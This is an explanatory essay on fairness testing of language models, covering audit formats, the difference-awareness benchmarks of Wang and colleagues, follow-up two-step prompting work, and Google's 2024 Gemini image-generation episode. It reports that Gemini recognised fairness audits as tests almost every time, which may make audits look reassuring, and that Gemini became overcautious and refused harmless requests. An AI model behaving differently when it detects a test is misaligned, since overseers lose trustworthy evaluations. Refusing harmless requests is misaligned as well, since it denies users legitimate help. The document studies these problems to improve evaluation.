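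The format of the test matters too. After correction for multiple tests, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) found no significant Black–white hiring gap in any model, whether the models rated or ranked candidates. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes what appears to be the same study, by Vohra and Ravikiran. The study covered hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of its 36 planned comparisons showed a significant effect after correction. Switching between rating and ranking changed the results about as much as changing the candidate's group did.

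Audits may give reassuring results partly because models recognise that they are being tested. When *The Audit Decides the Verdict* asked Gemini to classify the task, Gemini identified it as a fairness test in 96% to 100% of cases. Gemini's answer when asked does not prove that recognising the test affected its decisions, but employers would do better to test a model with their own prompts and job descriptions than to rely on a published audit.

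### When treating groups alike is the wrong answer

In hiring and lending, an auditor can reasonably ask that changing an applicant's name not change the answer. A general-purpose model also gets questions whose correct answer depends on the group a person belongs to. For example, US law has required men but not women to register for the military draft, so a model that gives the same answer for both to avoid discriminating is wrong.

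In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. They built eight sets of 2,000 questions to measure what those tests miss. In each set, 1,000 questions have a right answer that distinguishes between two groups, and the other 1,000 have one that treats them alike. Four sets are descriptive, with answers that depend on facts such as law or employment statistics. One of these questions asks whether a shop that bans headwear may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap or a hijab. The shop may ban the cap but has to accommodate religious practice. The other four sets are normative, with answers that depend on values, such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party.

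They use two scores:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / 1,000

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions made where groups should be treated alike)

Suppose a model answers 600 of the first 1,000 questions correctly and wrongly picks out a group in 200 of the second 1,000. It scores 0.60 on difference awareness and 600/(600 + 200) = 0.75 on the second measure. A model that always treats groups alike scores zero on difference awareness. A model that always picks out a group, and picks the right one whenever a distinction is due, scores 1 on difference awareness and 0.5 on the second measure.

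Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on popular fairness tests but rarely reached 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models scored higher on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. They could change a model's answer from the correct one, that women were overrepresented in an occupation, to the incorrect one, that neither sex was.

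The descriptive results are stronger evidence because the normative questions depend on disputed values. One set is about whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black or white Americans into an occupation, and "no additional effort" counts as wrong where Black Americans are underrepresented. An opponent of affirmative action who understood the questions and the facts would still score badly. Wang and colleagues accept that people may reject these values, and advise users to pick the sets that suit their purpose and not to average across them.

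Google ran into the same problem in February 2024, when its Gemini app began generating images of people. MobileSyrup (2024) reported that the app showed racially diverse people when users asked for Nazi-era German soldiers, and included non-white people among the US Founding Fathers. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported that Google suspended the feature on February 22.

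The next day, Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Because Google has users all over the world, it had tuned the feature to show a range of people in response to requests such as one for football players. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

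Variety is a sensible aim for a picture of football players, but Google mistakenly pursued it even when the request had already specified who should appear. Google needed a rule for when to aim for variety. Simply giving variety less weight would have made the soldiers more accurate only by making the footballers less varied.

### Who decides when differences matter?

The obvious remedy, letting the model decide case by case whether group membership is relevant, may bring back the stereotypes that equal treatment was meant to keep out. A model allowed to treat groups differently for a good reason can use almost any statistic as that reason. Wang and colleagues share this concern. When they prompted models to notice differences, difference awareness rose but contextual awareness fell, because the models also drew distinctions where they should not have.

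Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, are more optimistic. They suspect that models use equal treatment as a shortcut when they have to judge relevance and answer the question in a single step. They therefore ask the model first whether the case calls for equal or different treatment, and then for its answer. On the four normative sets, this two-step method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

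Their results for the first step are less encouraging. Half the questions in each set call for different treatment, so a model with good judgement should give that answer about half the time.

| Share of cases where the model said differences matter | Harmful assumptions | Offensive phrases | Affirmative action | Cultural appropriation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 100% | 100% | 81% |
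| Qwen3-8B | 54% | 64% | 100% | 65% |
| GLM-5.1 | 87% | 100% | 68% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26% | 99% | 38% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28% | 33% | 97% | 11% |

Most of these models switched from one blanket answer to another. A model that always draws a distinction can score well on difference awareness, because that measure counts only the questions where a distinction is right. On two of the four sets, giving the model the wrong answer to the first step barely changed its final decisions, so the extra step was not working as a judgement about relevance on those sets. The prompts called the two options "liberty" and "difference", which may have contributed to the imbalance.

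Another approach is for people to decide the scope in advance. Demir and colleagues worked with domain experts on a policy for sorting pairs of prompts into three classes, and had a language model apply it. In the first class, the group should not affect the answer, as with cooking instructions. In the second it should, as with a request for notable female filmmakers. In the third, such as advice before a blind date, either is acceptable. They applied the penalty only to the first class, and the model still used group information where the second class required it. They concede that the labels rest on contestable judgements. But others can dispute a published label more easily than a judgement the model makes afresh for each prompt.

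For decisions about people, the most important distinction is between questions about a group's record and questions about how to treat an individual. In the loan example, a model asked which group repaid more often should answer group A. When asked whether to approve a particular high applicant, it should give the same answer for either group, since high applicants are equally likely to repay in both. An employer or lender can require equal treatment in individual decisions without making the model give false answers about group records.
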